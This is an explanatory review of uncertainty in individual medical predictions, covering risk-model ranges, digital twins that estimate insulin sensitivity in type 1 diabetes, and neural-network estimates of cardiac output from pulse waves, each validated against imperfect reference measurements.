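The 39-point spread probably overstates the uncertainty for a doctor in Leuven, Belgium, where the 100 test patients came from, because the doctor could reasonably prefer a model trained there to one trained in Rome or Malmö. The 59,400 models also varied in quality, with AUROCs from 0.83 to 0.98 with the largest samples. However, every model started from the same six predictors, and other predictors would probably have increased the spread. The larger training sets were also synthetic, generated from about 1,000 real patients.

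Neural networks add another source of variation, because their training begins from random weights. In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) retrained models 100 times on simulated patients and on the GUSTO-I data. In the neural networks, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training, altered individual predicted risks about as much as drawing a new training sample. Logistic regression was more stable and often performed about as well overall. Miller and Blume therefore recommend choosing the more stable model when accuracy is similar.

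Outside simulations, researchers cannot check the coverage of these ranges, but they can check a model's calibration in groups of new patients. In an example from Riley and colleagues, a model predicted the risk of breast cancer recurrence within five years. Among women whose predicted risk was 20%, the actual risk was probably between 25% and 45%, so the model appears to have underestimated it. This check would catch an outdated or poorly fitted model, but it gives the same range to everyone with the same estimate, whatever their other characteristics.

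### When a wide range matters

Whether a range is too wide depends on the decision. Riley and colleagues suggest that, with a 10% risk threshold for statins, a range of 30 to 95% may be acceptable because every value in it favors treatment. A range of 5 to 30% is narrower but may be unacceptable because part of it favors no treatment. The 30 to 95% range could still be too wide for a decision with a higher threshold, such as whether to have a risky operation.

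The threshold also changes how much data a study needs. Riley and colleagues think 453 people are probably enough for the foot ulcer model if doctors start preventive treatment at a risk of 6%. The range for people with a previous ulcer or amputation and no other sign is 5 to 30%, but the probability that their risk is below 6% is only about 5%. If the threshold were 20% because the treatment was expensive or had side effects, many more of these people could be misclassified. The study would then need about 1,224 people to narrow their range to 15 percentage points.

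Collecting more data helps little when a risk is very close to the threshold. People whose only sign is a numb foot have a risk of 6.3%, and even data from 9,126 participants would give a range of 5 to 7%, which still includes the 6% threshold.

### The dispute over showing ranges

In decision theory, a treatment decision is not ambiguous just because the range around a patient's risk includes the threshold, though *Extending ROC Analysis to Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction with an Interval-Based AUC (iAUC)* (2026) describes it that way. A treatment threshold of 10% implies that the benefit of treating someone who would otherwise have a heart attack is nine times the harm of treating someone who would not. If the harm is 1 unit, treating a person with risk *p* has an average net benefit of 9*p* − (1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 1 units.

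Suppose a patient's risk is equally likely to be 5% or 25%. Treatment is worth −0.5 units in the first case and 1.5 in the second, an average of 0.5. It is also worth 0.5 to a patient whose risk is known to be 15%, because its value rises in a straight line with risk. Only the average risk therefore affects the choice, and the doctor should treat both patients.

Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis*, defend this principle for the related question of whether to use a model at all. They describe a statistician choosing between two buses to the station. One has arrived in time for the train 70% of the time and the other 67%, a difference that could easily be chance. The statistician still has to take one, and should take the first. Requiring statistical significance would mean rejecting useful models. In their prostate biopsy example, even a study of 250,000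 patients would have had little power to show that, at a 5% threshold, a good model was better than biopsying everyone.

Gerds and Kattan oppose confidence intervals around predicted probabilities for a different reason. In their textbook on risk models, they write that the intervals are of limited use mainly because of how people interpret them. A risk of 30% already expresses uncertainty about what will happen, and it is hard to explain that the 30% is itself uncertain.

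Riley and colleagues want every model to provide ranges, and they cite Banerji and colleagues and Kompa, Snoek and Beam as sharing this view. They accept that the best guess can guide the immediate decision, but they argue that the range shows whether to gather more information first. Suppose a further test in the statin example could show whether the patient's risk was 5% or 25%. The doctor would then treat only at 25%, for an average of 0.75 units instead of 0.5, so the test would be worth up to 0.25 units. It would be worth nothing if the risk were known to be 15%, or if the range were 30 to 95%. Vickers and colleagues also say that uncertainty should guide further research, so the two groups disagree less about the theory than about what to show doctors and patients.

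The range can also change the best guess. In another prostate biopsy example from Riley and colleagues, a man would choose a biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 5%. The model's equation gives 5.1%, but the average of his bootstrapped risks is 4.7%, because their distribution is lopsided. Under decision theory, he should use the average, so someone has to calculate the distribution even if he never sees it. Using 5.1% instead would do little harm, because the two choices are almost equally good that close to the threshold.

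The stronger reason to report ranges is probably that they can show when a model should not be trusted. The decision-theory argument works only if the average risk is sound, and a model that gives a patient a 24% risk with a range of 8 to 58% rests on very little data. A reviewer or hospital that saw many such ranges could reject the model, but would not see the problem from the 24% alone. A narrow range usually leaves out the effect of the choices that Barreñada and colleagues varied, so it is weaker evidence for a model than a wide range is against it.

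Ranges can be available without being shown to every patient. When Riley and colleagues talked with patient groups, people generally wanted to know how uncertain their own prediction was. One person recalled a consultant giving a relative with Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, a 70% chance of survival. The person said that knowing the range might have changed the treatment, but accepted that some families would not want to know it. The researchers advise against showing ranges by default, partly out of concern that they could cause anxiety and loss of trust. Experiments on how people read ranges give mixed guidance.

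Steyerberg (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Patient-level Predictions*, suggests the "number of patients like you" as a more intuitive alternative to an interval. He also lists as an open question whether uncertainty about a risk can change the best decision when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. The statin arithmetic suggests it does not if the harms and benefits are fixed, because the 10% threshold already reflects that imbalance. But the calculation leaves out a patient's dislike of not knowing the risk, which could change the decision.

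## Insulin sensitivity inferred by a digital twin

A laboratory can measure a person's insulin sensitivity fairly well, unlike their risk of a heart attack. But few patients have the test, and the result soon goes out of date, so daily care depends on estimates.

Insulin lets glucose pass from the blood into the body's cells. People with type 1 diabetes make none, so they inject it or wear a pump, and the right dose depends on how strongly their body responds to it. Too much insulin can lower glucose to a life-threatening level, while too little lets glucose rise, which harms the body over the years.

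### The laboratory test

The reference standard for insulin sensitivity is the hyperinsulinemic-euglycemic clamp. *Plant-based diets, insulin sensitivity and inflammation in elderly men* describes a version in which staff place two intravenous lines and infuse insulin at a constant rate for two hours. They measure blood glucose every five minutes and infuse just enough glucose to keep it normal. The tissues remove glucose as fast as staff add it, so the average glucose infusion rate in the final hour measures how strongly the body responds to insulin. According to *Insulin Resistance*, a rate below 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per minute usually counts as insulin resistance.

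Repeat clamps in the same group of elderly men varied by about 12%. A result of 6 is therefore compatible with a long-run average from about 4.6 to 7.4, a range that spans the cutoff. The clamp is also biased in very insulin-resistant people, because their livers keep making glucose during the test. *Recognizing the Role of Insulin Resistance in Polycystic Ovary Syndrome* notes that the result then understates how much glucose the tissues take up.

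For daily care, the larger problem is that insulin sensitivity changes. *Joint State-Parameter Inference Enhances Estimation Performance in Model-Based Digital Therapeutics* (Banitalebi Dehkordi, Naik and colleagues, 2026) lists exercise, stress, illness and the time of day among the causes. A clamp measurement on Monday is therefore a poor guide to insulin sensitivity on Thursday evening after a run. Many people with type 1 diabetes, however, wear a sensor that reads glucose under the skin every five minutes, and they record their insulin doses and roughly how much carbohydrate they eat. A digital twin is a computer model of one patient that uses these data to estimate hidden values such as insulin sensitivity, and can then simulate the effect of a different dose or meal.

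### How the model links insulin to glucose

Hoang, Bissoto and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-Time Digital Twin for Type 1 Diabetes using Simulation-Based Inference*, worked with a simplified version of the UVA/Padova simulator of type 1 diabetes. US regulators accepted the original simulator in place of animal trials for testing insulin-dosing algorithms, as *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) recounts. Two equations form its core:

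d*G*/d*t* = −*X*·*G* − *SG*·(*G* − *G*b) + *R*/*V*G

d*X*/d*t* = *p*₂·[*SI*·(*I* − *I*b) − *X*]

The first equation gives the change in blood glucose, *G*, from minute to minute. Insulin removes a fraction *X* of the glucose each minute. Glucose also drifts back toward the person's basal level, *G*b, at a rate *SG* that does not depend on extra insulin. Food adds glucose at a rate *R*, spread over the volume *V*G.

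In the second equation, *SI* is insulin sensitivity and *I* − *I*b is how far blood insulin is above its basal level. Insulin's effect, *X*, moves toward their product at a speed set by *p*₂. If insulin is 20 mU/L above its basal level and *SI* is 0.0005, *X* settles at 0.01, so insulin removes 1% of the glucose every minute.

Other equations track each insulin dose from the skin to the blood and each meal through the stomach and gut. A final equation describes the sensor, which measures glucose in the fluid between cells. Its readings lag behind blood glucose and contain errors of their own. In the model, insulin also has a stronger effect when glucose is low, but the example below leaves this out.

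### Two patients with nearly the same curve

The table shows two invented patients with a basal glucose of 120 mg/dL. Both start at 200 mg/dL and absorb no food, and their insulin stays 20 units above its basal level.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin sensitivity (*SI*) | 0.0005 | 0.000375 |
| Drift back to basal (*SG*) | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| Glucose after 20 minutes | 154 | 152 |
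| Glucose after 40 minutes | 123 | 125 |
| Glucose after 60 minutes | 102 | 109 |
| Glucose after 90 minutes | 83 | 97 |

Patient A is a third more sensitive to insulin than patient B, but their glucose curves stay within 2 mg/dL of each other for 40 minutes. Banitalebi Dehkordi and colleagues gave their simulated sensor a random error of about 5 mg/dL, which would hide such a difference in any one reading. The curves separate once glucose falls below 120 mg/dL, because the drift then pushes glucose up while insulin still pushes it down. A doctor who mistook A for B would underestimate how far A's glucose could fall.

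This trade-off makes real tests hard to interpret. *A graphical method for practical and informative identifiability analyses of physiological models* explains that only people with normal glucose tolerance drop below their basal level in a typical test, so the two values are hardest to separate in people with insulin resistance. Panunzi, De Gaetano and Mingrone (2010), in *Advantages of the single delay model for the assessment of insulin sensitivity*, fitted the classic version of these equations to 74 glucose tests. In 36 of them, the uncertainty in insulin sensitivity was more than half the estimate. They were proposing a rival model, which did much better, but the trade-off follows from the classic equations no matter who fits them.

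Insulin sensitivity, *SI*, also trades off exactly against *V*I, the volume through which injected insulin spreads. If both double, every insulin concentration halves and each unit of concentration has twice the effect, so the glucose curve does not change. Hoang and colleagues handle this by fixing *V*I at a population average. If a patient's true volume is 25% above average, the estimate of *SI* will be 20% too low, and no number of glucose readings can reveal the error. The error range for *SI* omits this uncertainty. Blood tests for insulin would help, and *Model Discovery Agent* adds one every 15 minutes for its simulated patients.

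Estimating insulin sensitivity from glucose alone is even harder for people who make their own insulin. *Observability and Structural Identifiability of Nonlinear Biological Systems* (2018) finds that in one standard model of such people, neither insulin secretion nor insulin sensitivity can be determined without further information. In type 1 diabetes, by contrast, all the insulin comes from doses that the patient or the pump records.

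*Offline and online data assimilation for real-time blood glucose forecasting* (2017), on type 2 diabetes, found that fixing more parameters made the remaining ones easier to determine but made the glucose forecasts worse.

### Learning the posterior from simulations

ReplayBG, the older method that Hoang and colleagues used for comparison, relies on Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling. It tries one set of parameter values after another, simulates the glucose curve for each, and spends more time on sets that make the patient's readings more probable. This requires a formula for the probability of the readings, which usually means assuming simple bell-shaped errors. The sampling also has to be rerun for every patient, and took about 46 minutes per case.

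Simulation-based inference does most of its computation in advance and needs no such formula. Hoang and colleagues used it to estimate 17 unknowns. Eight are physiological values, including *SI*, *SG* and *G*b. The other nine describe the patient's state when the record begins, such as how much food is still in the stomach and how much insulin is still under the skin.

1. Draw a set of physiological values from the prior.
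2. Simulate 44 hours of glucose for a patient with those values, and cut out a random stretch of 22 hours. The patient's state at the start of that stretch supplies the nine starting values.
3. Keep the 264 sensor readings from the stretch, one every five minutes, together with the 17 true values that produced them. Discard the run if any reading is outside 40 to 400 mg/dL.
4. Repeat until 5,000 simulated patients remain.
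5. Train a neural network that takes in the 264 readings and returns a probability distribution over the 17 unknowns. Training adjusts the network to give the true values as high a probability as possible.
6. For a new patient, enter the readings and draw 1,000 sets of values from the distribution. The middle 95% of the draws for *SI* form its 95% credible interval.

Step 5 leads to the posterior distribution because different patients can produce similar readings. Suppose 100 of the simulated records look alike, and 70 come from patients with high insulin sensitivity and 30 from patients with low. A network that gave high sensitivity a probability of 99% would score well on the 70 and very badly on the 30. The score is the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct answer, and its average over the 100 records is best when the network gives high sensitivity exactly 70%.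 How often a set of values appears among similar records depends on how common it is in the prior and how likely it is to produce such readings, and these two factors also determine its posterior probability.

Training took 161 seconds, and each new case took about three.

### Checking the ranges with simulated patients

A network may learn the posterior badly, so its ranges need a test. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) proposed one that needs only the simulator. Researchers draw a true value from the prior, simulate readings from it, and have the method draw, say, 99 values from its posterior. They then count how many are below the true value, which gives a rank from 0 to 99.

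If the method is correct, the true value and the 99 draws all come from the same distribution, so the true value is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks. (The guarantee for conformal prediction relies on a similar argument.) A bar chart of the ranks over many simulated patients should be flat, and if it isn't, its shape shows what is wrong.

| Shape of the chart | What is wrong with the posteriors |
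|---|---|
| Flat | Nothing that this test can detect |
| High at both ends | Too narrow on average |
| High in the middle | Too wide on average |
| Rising toward high ranks | Too low on average |

Talts and colleagues warn against judging a method on a single simulated patient. A correct 95% range should miss the true value once in 20 times, and a faulty method with very wide ranges would pass.

Checking the coverage of 95% ranges is a simpler version of the same test, because a range contains the true value when that value's rank is in the middle 95%. But it can overlook some faults, since coverage could still be 95% if every miss were on the same side.

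Both tests need many repetitions, which favors methods that can reuse a trained network. At the speeds Hoang and colleagues report, the network would take about an hour to process 1,000 simulated patients, and ReplayBG would take 32 days.

*GenSBI* (2026) notes that a correct posterior must pass simulation-based calibration, but an uninformative one can pass too. A method that ignored the readings and always returned the prior would still produce a flat chart, because its values would come from the same distribution as the true ones. Researchers therefore also have to check how wide the ranges are. Talts and colleagues stress that the test checks only the computation, not whether the model is right.

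### A better fit with the wrong values

Hoang and colleagues tested their network on 50 simulated patients whose true values they had set. On average, its 95% ranges contained the true value 96.5% of the time, compared with 23.25% for ReplayBG. If the team scored eight physiological values for each patient, those percentages correspond to 386 and 93 of 400 checks. The average is reassuring, but 50 patients are too few to test each value separately, because even with perfectly calibrated ranges, chance could move the coverage of one value by about six percentage points either way.

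The network's estimates were also closer to the true values. Its typical error for basal glucose was 5 mg/dL, compared with 19 mg/dL for ReplayBG. But ReplayBG reproduced the observed glucose curve better. The table shows the average gap between simulated and actual glucose, as a percentage of the actual value.

| | ReplayBG | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| The observed day | 6.73% | 12.60% |
| The next day | 20.20% | 14.84% |
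| The same day with different meals | 15.05% | 12.68% |

Anyone who had data from only the observed day would have chosen the wrong method. The next-day errors varied widely between patients, and by a rough calculation the difference between the methods is about twice its standard error. The difference in coverage is far too large to be due to chance.

Hoang and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the starting state. ReplayBG assumes that the patient starts in a steady state, with no food or insulin for at least four hours before the record begins. The test records started at random moments, so a simulated patient might still have been digesting lunch. Glucose would then rise in the first hour with no meal in the record to explain it, and ReplayBG would fit the rise by changing something else, such as basal glucose or insulin sensitivity. These wrong values would distort the next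 day's forecast, when the lunch no longer affects glucose.

The same assumption can explain ReplayBG's narrow ranges. When the method assumes a steady start, only a small set of values fits the 264 readings well, so the estimated range is narrow. Misspecified models often produce narrow ranges in this way.

The test conditions favored the new method. It was trained on data from the same simulator, prior and random starting times as the test, while the test violated ReplayBG's main assumption. The study did not test ReplayBG with the correct starting state, so it doesn't show how much of the gap came from that assumption and how much from the sampling method. A careful user of ReplayBG could also choose records that begin after a night without food or extra insulin.

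The error on the observed day was 12.60%. The true values would reproduce the record to within the sensor's noise, which ReplayBG's result suggests is no more than about 7%. The network's ranges are therefore probably wider than the data require, even though their coverage is about right. Training on more than 5,000 simulated patients might narrow them.

### When patients differ from the simulator

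Hoang and colleagues tested their network only on simulated patients, and it could not yet handle real ones. Its only input is the glucose readings, and every simulated patient in training followed the same schedule of meals and insulin. It would therefore interpret the readings of someone who ate at other times as if that person had followed the schedule. This would be the same kind of error as ReplayBG's, caused by a different assumption, and the 96.5% coverage would not reveal it. The team plans to train the network on varied schedules.

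Even then, real patients would differ from the simulator in other ways. The model holds insulin sensitivity constant for 22 hours. Patients also misjudge how much carbohydrate they eat, which *Stochastic virtual population in type 1 diabetes* lists among the main difficulties in estimating such models.

The two methods probably fail differently when the model is wrong. *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) notes that Markov chain Monte Carlo converges on the values that bring the wrong model closest to the real process, so even a wrong estimate has a clear meaning. A neural network has to extrapolate when the readings are unlike its training data, and its estimate then has no such clear meaning. *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) reports that the result can be overconfident or biased, and that no method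 fully solves the problem when the simulator's structure is wrong. Estimating cardiac output from a pulse wave involves the same step from simulation to real patients.

Glucose simulated from the estimated values can closely match the patient's readings even when the estimates are wrong. ReplayBG's simulation had an error under 7% on the observed day, but most of its ranges did not contain the true values. Comparing the simulation with readings from a later day, or from a day with different meals, is a much better test.

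Banitalebi Dehkordi and colleagues tried to remove one mismatch by letting insulin sensitivity change over time. Their method updates its estimates of glucose and three kinds of insulin sensitivity with each new sensor reading. They tested it on 20 virtual patients from a different simulator, who exercised for two hours on the first day. The typical error in estimated glucose that day was 6.9 mg/dL, compared with 10.3 mg/dL for a standard method with fixed sensitivity. This test is harder than using the same model to generate and interpret the data, although the simulator is an extension of the model they used. They also represented the uncertainty in sensitivity with only five candidate sets of values, too few to describe the edges of a 95% range.

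### Evidence from real patients

Escorihuela-Altaba, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-driven Personalization of a Glucoregulatory Model for Digital Twin Therapeutics*, fitted a similar model to 192 people with type 1 diabetes. They used seven days of each person's records to estimate up to eight of the model's 15 parameters, then forecast glucose over the next three days. The typical error of a forecast one hour ahead was 70 mg/dL with population averages and about 30 mg/dL with personal values. Estimating six parameters worked almost as well as estimating eight.

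The personal values look doubtful. The team let each parameter vary from a tenth of its average to twice its average, and the estimates for insulin volume, insulin clearance, glucose volume and one kind of insulin sensitivity often ended up at one of those limits. So many people are unlikely to have values exactly at a limit. Escorihuela-Altaba and colleagues suspect that errors in one parameter compensate for errors in another, as *V*I and *SI* do in the example above. They did not analyze identifiability and gave no error ranges for the parameters.

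Giving the model the patient's upcoming meals and insulin doses barely improved its forecasts. Around meals and injections, the error an hour ahead was 36.2 mg/dL with this information and 36.7 without it. The team thinks this is because the recorded times and amounts often don't match what the sensor shows. Fitted models that responded too weakly to food and insulin could also explain the result, and the study can't distinguish between the two explanations.

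A digital twin that will advise on insulin doses has to predict the response to insulin correctly. In *Forecasting accuracy is not enough*, Ibrahim, Banjar and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on the records of individual patients, 13 in one group and 12 in another. Repeating the last glucose reading gave better forecasts one and two hours ahead than any of the networks, although this method cannot represent the effect of a dose. When the researchers raised the simulated insulin dose, one version of their network predicted higher glucose. People often take insulin when their glucose is already rising, so a network trained only on records can easily learn that insulin raises glucose. Adding a training penalty for responses in the wrong direction corrected this. The test covers only the direction of the response, but a dosing decision also depends on its size.

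In a trial described in the UVA Center for Diabetes Technology's *digital twin technology* (2025), people with automated insulin pumps used digital twins to simulate changes to their settings before making them. The share of time their glucose was in the safe range rose from 72% to 77%. The trial lasted six months and had 72 participants, according to Myshko's *Digital Twin Technology Enhances Blood Sugar Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (2025). The improvement is good evidence that the tool is useful, but the trial didn't test whether its estimates of insulin sensitivity were correct. Patients might benefit from trying out settings on a model that is only roughly right.

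Testing the estimates themselves requires an independent measurement of insulin sensitivity in the same people. *Leveraging continuous glucose monitoring for personalized modeling of insulin-regulated glucose metabolism* describes a study that took sensor readings and blood samples from people with overweight or obesity during a glucose test. The models' estimates were associated with measures of insulin sensitivity, but an association cannot show whether the range around one person's estimate contains the true value.

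## Cardiac output inferred from a pulse wave

Researchers can rarely check an estimate of insulin sensitivity against a measured value, because few people with diabetes ever have a clamp test. During major surgery, however, a monitor often displays the patient's cardiac output every few seconds, so researchers can compare a model's estimates with the monitor's readings minute by minute. But those readings have large errors of their own.

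Cardiac output is the volume of blood the heart pumps in a minute. It equals the heart rate times the stroke volume, which is the volume the heart ejects with each beat. A heart that beats 70 times a minute and ejects 70 milliliters each time has an output of 4.9 liters per minute. Systemic vascular resistance measures how strongly the blood vessels oppose the flow, and is roughly the average blood pressure divided by the cardiac output. A patient's blood pressure can fall because the heart pumps too little or because the vessels have relaxed, and the two causes need different treatments.

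### The bedside reference

The best clinical measurement of cardiac output is thermodilution. In the classic version, a doctor threads a catheter through the right side of the heart into the pulmonary artery and injects cold fluid. A sensor downstream records the dip in temperature, which is smaller and shorter when blood flows faster. *Accuracy and precision of non-invasive cardiac output monitoring by electrical cardiometry* (Sanders, Servaas and Slagt, 2019) calls thermodilution the gold standard but notes that it is invasive and carries a risk of complications.

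Many hospitals therefore use pulse wave analysis, which needs only a thin catheter in an artery, often at the wrist. The catheter records the pressure wave of each heartbeat, and a monitor calculates cardiac output from the wave's shape. Flick, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement of minimally invasive pulse wave analysis*, pooled 92 studies that compared such monitors with thermodilution in 3,111 patients. The percentage error, the standard measure of disagreement, is twice the standard deviation of the differences divided by the average output. It was 44% (95% confidence interval 38 to 50%). The average difference was close to zero, but individual differences ranged from about −2.6 to +2.4 liters per minute, or about half of a normal output in either direction.

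Under a common rule, a device is acceptable if its percentage error is below 30%. *Comparison the accuracy and trending ability of cardiac index* traces the rule to a 1999 proposal based on the assumption that thermodilution is precise to within 20%. If the two methods' errors are independent, a new device with the same precision would differ from thermodilution by √(20² + 20²), or about 28%. By the same arithmetic, a disagreement of 44% implies that pulse wave monitors are precise only to within about 39%.

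### From simulated arteries to surgical patients

In December 2024, Manduchi, Wehenkel and colleagues at ETH Zurich and Apple used a blood flow simulator to try to estimate cardiac output from the same pressure wave (*Leveraging Cardiovascular Simulations for In-Vivo Prediction of Cardiac Biomarkers*).

1. Draw a random heart rate, stroke volume, height and other properties for each of 80,000 virtual people aged 25 to 75.
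2. Simulate the blood flow through the 116 largest arteries and record the pressure wave near the wrist.
3. Discard people with implausible blood pressures, which leaves 32,246.
4. Repeat each person's heartbeat to fill eight seconds and add random noise.
5. Train a neural network on 70% of these people, by the same simulation-based inference that Hoang and colleagues used for insulin sensitivity. For each wave, the network returns a posterior distribution for cardiac output, vascular resistance, heart rate and the time the heart takes to eject blood.

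The real waves came from a public collection of data from 6,388 operations at Seoul National University Hospital, which Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) describe in *VitalDB, a high-fidelity multi-parameter vital signs database in surgical patients*. The test set had 10,348 eight-second recordings from only 49 patients, about 28 minutes per patient.

The team used a rank correlation to measure how well each patient's estimates tracked the monitor's readings. It is 1 if the two always rise and fall together. For cardiac output, most patients had a correlation above 0.7, although the network was trained without any real waves. Tracking was weaker for vascular resistance.

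The absolute values were much less reliable. Manduchi and colleagues write in their discussion that the network could not predict them, yet elsewhere they describe its average relative error as in line with current devices, citing the 30% threshold. That comparison is too generous, because the threshold is a limit that about 95% of differences should stay within. If errors are bell-shaped, a device that just meets the threshold has an average error of about 12%, and one with an average error of 30% has a percentage error of about 75%.

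A year later, the same group published exact figures in *Hybrid Modeling of Photoplethysmography for Non-invasive Monitoring of Cardiovascular Parameters* (Palumbo, Saengkyongam and colleagues, 2025). They tested 128 patients from the Seoul data and also tried to replace the arterial catheter with a light sensor on the finger. Their main method uses one network to generate ten plausible arterial waves for each finger signal, then applies the simulator-trained network to each wave. The first three columns of numbers are average correlations with the monitor, and the last is the average error in liters per minute.

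| Signal and training | Cardiac output | Stroke volume | Resistance | Error in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arterial wave, simulated patients | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 1.27 |
| Finger signal turned into arterial waves | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 1.43 |
| Finger signal, simulated patients | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 1.55 |
| Finger signal, real patients with monitor readings | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 1.33 |

The network trained on real patients tracked changes worst but had the second-smallest error in cardiac output. A method can have a fairly small absolute error without detecting any change if it gives everyone a value near the average. Changes in stroke volume are harder to track than changes in cardiac output, because cardiac output also depends on heart rate, which all four methods estimated well.

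Even the best average error, 1.27 L/min, is a quarter of a normal output. Palumbo and colleagues point out that their network treats each eight-second segment separately and has no information about the patient's physiology, such as features that determine their usual stroke volume. The estimates can therefore track changes in a patient's output but stay too high or too low throughout the operation.

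Manduchi and colleagues attribute the weak result for resistance to flaws in the simulator and possibly unreliable resistance values from the monitor. The data processing may also have contributed, because the team filtered out frequencies below half a cycle per second, which removes the average blood pressure. Resistance is roughly that pressure divided by cardiac output, so the network had to infer resistance from the shape and size of the pulse alone. A doctor could instead divide the measured pressure by the estimated output.

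### The gap between simulation and patients

In an earlier version of the project, *Simulation-based Inference for Cardiovascular Models* (2023), Wehenkel, Manduchi and colleagues trained a network whose ranges had almost perfect coverage on simulated patients. When they applied it to 547 real intensive care patients, its heart rate estimates remained accurate, but its error in ejection time was nearly as large as if it had used only the prior and not the wave. Heart rate depends only on the spacing of the beats, which the simulator reproduces well, but ejection time depends on the shape of the flow out of the heart, which the simulator describes with just five numbers.

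To narrow the gap, Manduchi and colleagues adjusted the network with data from a few real patients. They kept the part that produces the posterior fixed and retrained only the part that processes the wave, giving real and simulated data equal weight. With few labeled patients, this version had better correlations and smaller errors than networks trained on simulated or real data alone. However, the labels came from the same kind of monitor as the test readings, so the gain is in agreement with the monitor, and some of it may come from learning the monitor's errors.

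Another approach is to learn a correction for the mismatch. *Inferring Optical Tissue Properties from Photoplethysmography using Hybrid Amortized Inference* (2025) tested one on light-sensor signals that the researchers had deliberately made different from the simulator's. The correction matched or beat two alternatives in every test. It helped most when the sensor was off by a constant amount, which is the kind of error it assumes, but nobody knows in advance what form the mismatch takes in real patients.

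### Ranking errors and covering them

Manduchi and colleagues used simulated patients to test their claim that a 95% range contains the true value 95% of the time. They compared stated coverage with actual coverage at credibility levels from 0 to 100%, and the average gap was small at nearly all noise levels. A network trained on clean signals failed this test on noisy ones, so the result depends on the simulated noise resembling the noise in practice.

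In data from real patients, discarding the estimates with the widest posteriors reduced the average difference from the monitor for heart rate, cardiac output and resistance. Wide posteriors can therefore help identify bad recordings, and many of the waves with the most uncertain heart rates were visibly noisy. But the result shows only that wider ranges tend to go with larger errors, not that the ranges are the right width.

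The invented example below has three groups of recordings of equal size. The errors follow a bell curve and are in liters per minute. Model A adjusts its error range for each recording, while model B uses the same range for all of them.

| Recording | Average error | Model A's 95% range | Model A's coverage | Model B's 95% range | Model B's coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.4 | ±0.4 | 58% | ±2.3 | 100% |
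| Some noise | 0.8 | ±0.8 | 58% | ±2.3 | 98% |
| Very noisy | 1.2 | ±1.2 | 58% | ±2.3 | 87% |

Model A ranks the recordings perfectly by uncertainty. Discarding the third with the widest ranges lowers the average error from 0.8 to 0.6, just as in the test on real patients. But its 95% ranges miss the true value 42% of the time, and would have to be about two and a half times as wide to contain it 95% of the time. Model B's ranges do contain the true value 95% of the time overall, but they don't show which recordings to distrust.

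A model's estimates can correlate perfectly with a patient's true cardiac output even if its error ranges never contain the true value. This happens, for example, when every estimate is 1.5 liters per minute too low and the ranges extend only 1 liter per minute either way.

### When the reference device is wrong

Checking coverage on the 49 patients by counting how often the ranges contain the monitor's reading could be misleading in either direction. Suppose a model gives an output of 5 with a 95% range of 4 to 6, and the monitor's errors have a standard deviation of 1.2, close to what the pooled studies imply. The model and the monitor might err independently, or something such as stiff arteries might distort the wave and bias both in the same way.

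| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the model's error | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Standard deviation of the monitor's error | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Standard deviation of the gap between them | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Range contains the true output | 95% | 56% |
| Range contains the monitor's reading | 56% | 95% |

If the errors are independent, a correct range looks far too narrow. A hospital that widened it until it contained 95% of the monitor's readings would end up with ±2.5 liters, two and a half times the correct width. If the errors are shared, the hospital would see 95% coverage and leave the range unchanged, even though it missed the true output 44% of the time.

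The network and the monitors in the Seoul data could plausibly share errors. Most of the cardiac output monitors were of two types, Vigileo and EV1000. Vigileo works with the FloTrac sensor, which calculates output from the arterial pressure wave and the patient's demographic details, according to *Monitoring in the Intensive Care*. The network also uses the arterial wave and the patient's age. *Prediction of Fluid Responsiveness Using Combined End-Expiratory and End-Inspiratory Occlusion Tests* describes an EV1000 running on FloTrac, but the EV1000 can also use a system that staff calibrate by thermodilution, which would make its errors less dependent on the wave.

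The monitor's errors are also partly systematic. *Cardiac Output Assessed by Invasive and Minimally Invasive Techniques* cites studies in which FloTrac agreed poorly with thermodilution in liver surgery patients with low vascular resistance. Its trends can also be wrong. *Comparison between Fourth-Generation FloTrac/Vigileo System and Continuous Thermodilution Technique* found a percentage error of 66% in 30 heart bypass patients, and changes in the two methods agreed only 61 to 75% of the time. The tracking results above therefore show correlation with a monitor that may itself track imperfectly.

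In simulations by Einbinder and colleagues, upward-biased labels caused low coverage, but not when the training labels were clean and only the calibration labels were biased. This is some reassurance for a network trained in a simulator, which also learns from labels without measurement error. However, unlike a simulator's labels, their clean labels came from the same process as the test cases.

### Sizing ranges without labels

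If the reference is this unreliable, it would help to set the error ranges without one. Several recent projects on body signals nearly do this, but they all need measured values at some stage.

*Towards Trustworthy Vital Sign Forecasting* (Wang, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) estimates error ranges for a network that forecasts vital signs such as heart rate and blood pressure. A second network is trained to reconstruct the original input from the first network's internal representation of it. If the reconstruction is poor, the patient's signals are probably unlike the training data, and the forecast should have a wider range. The reconstruction error can be computed without labels, so a hospital could monitor it continuously. Converting it into a range width does require measured values, because the width is based on the forecast errors in past cases with similar reconstruction errors.

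On minute-by-minute data from 121 intensive care patients, this method and a variant that fits a formula to the errors came closer to 95% coverage than conformal methods, with slightly wider ranges. On hourly data with fewer past cases, only the variant did well. Checking these forecasts takes no extra measurement, because a heart rate forecast for 10:05 can be compared with the monitor at 10:05, but cardiac output can't be checked this way.

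The European project QUMPHY compared eight ways of attaching uncertainty to estimates from light sensors, including estimates of blood pressure, in its *Report on developing methods on uncertainty quantification* (2026). The methods are not label-free, since they used pressure readings from an arterial catheter, but the results show that labels from one group of patients can transfer poorly to another. When the same patients appeared in the calibration and test data, conformal prediction raised the coverage of 68% ranges for systolic pressure from about 65% to 68%. When the test patients were new, it lowered coverage from 68% to 63% with one network and from 65% to 59% with another. The 95% ranges were less affected, with coverage between 92% and 95% after calibration.

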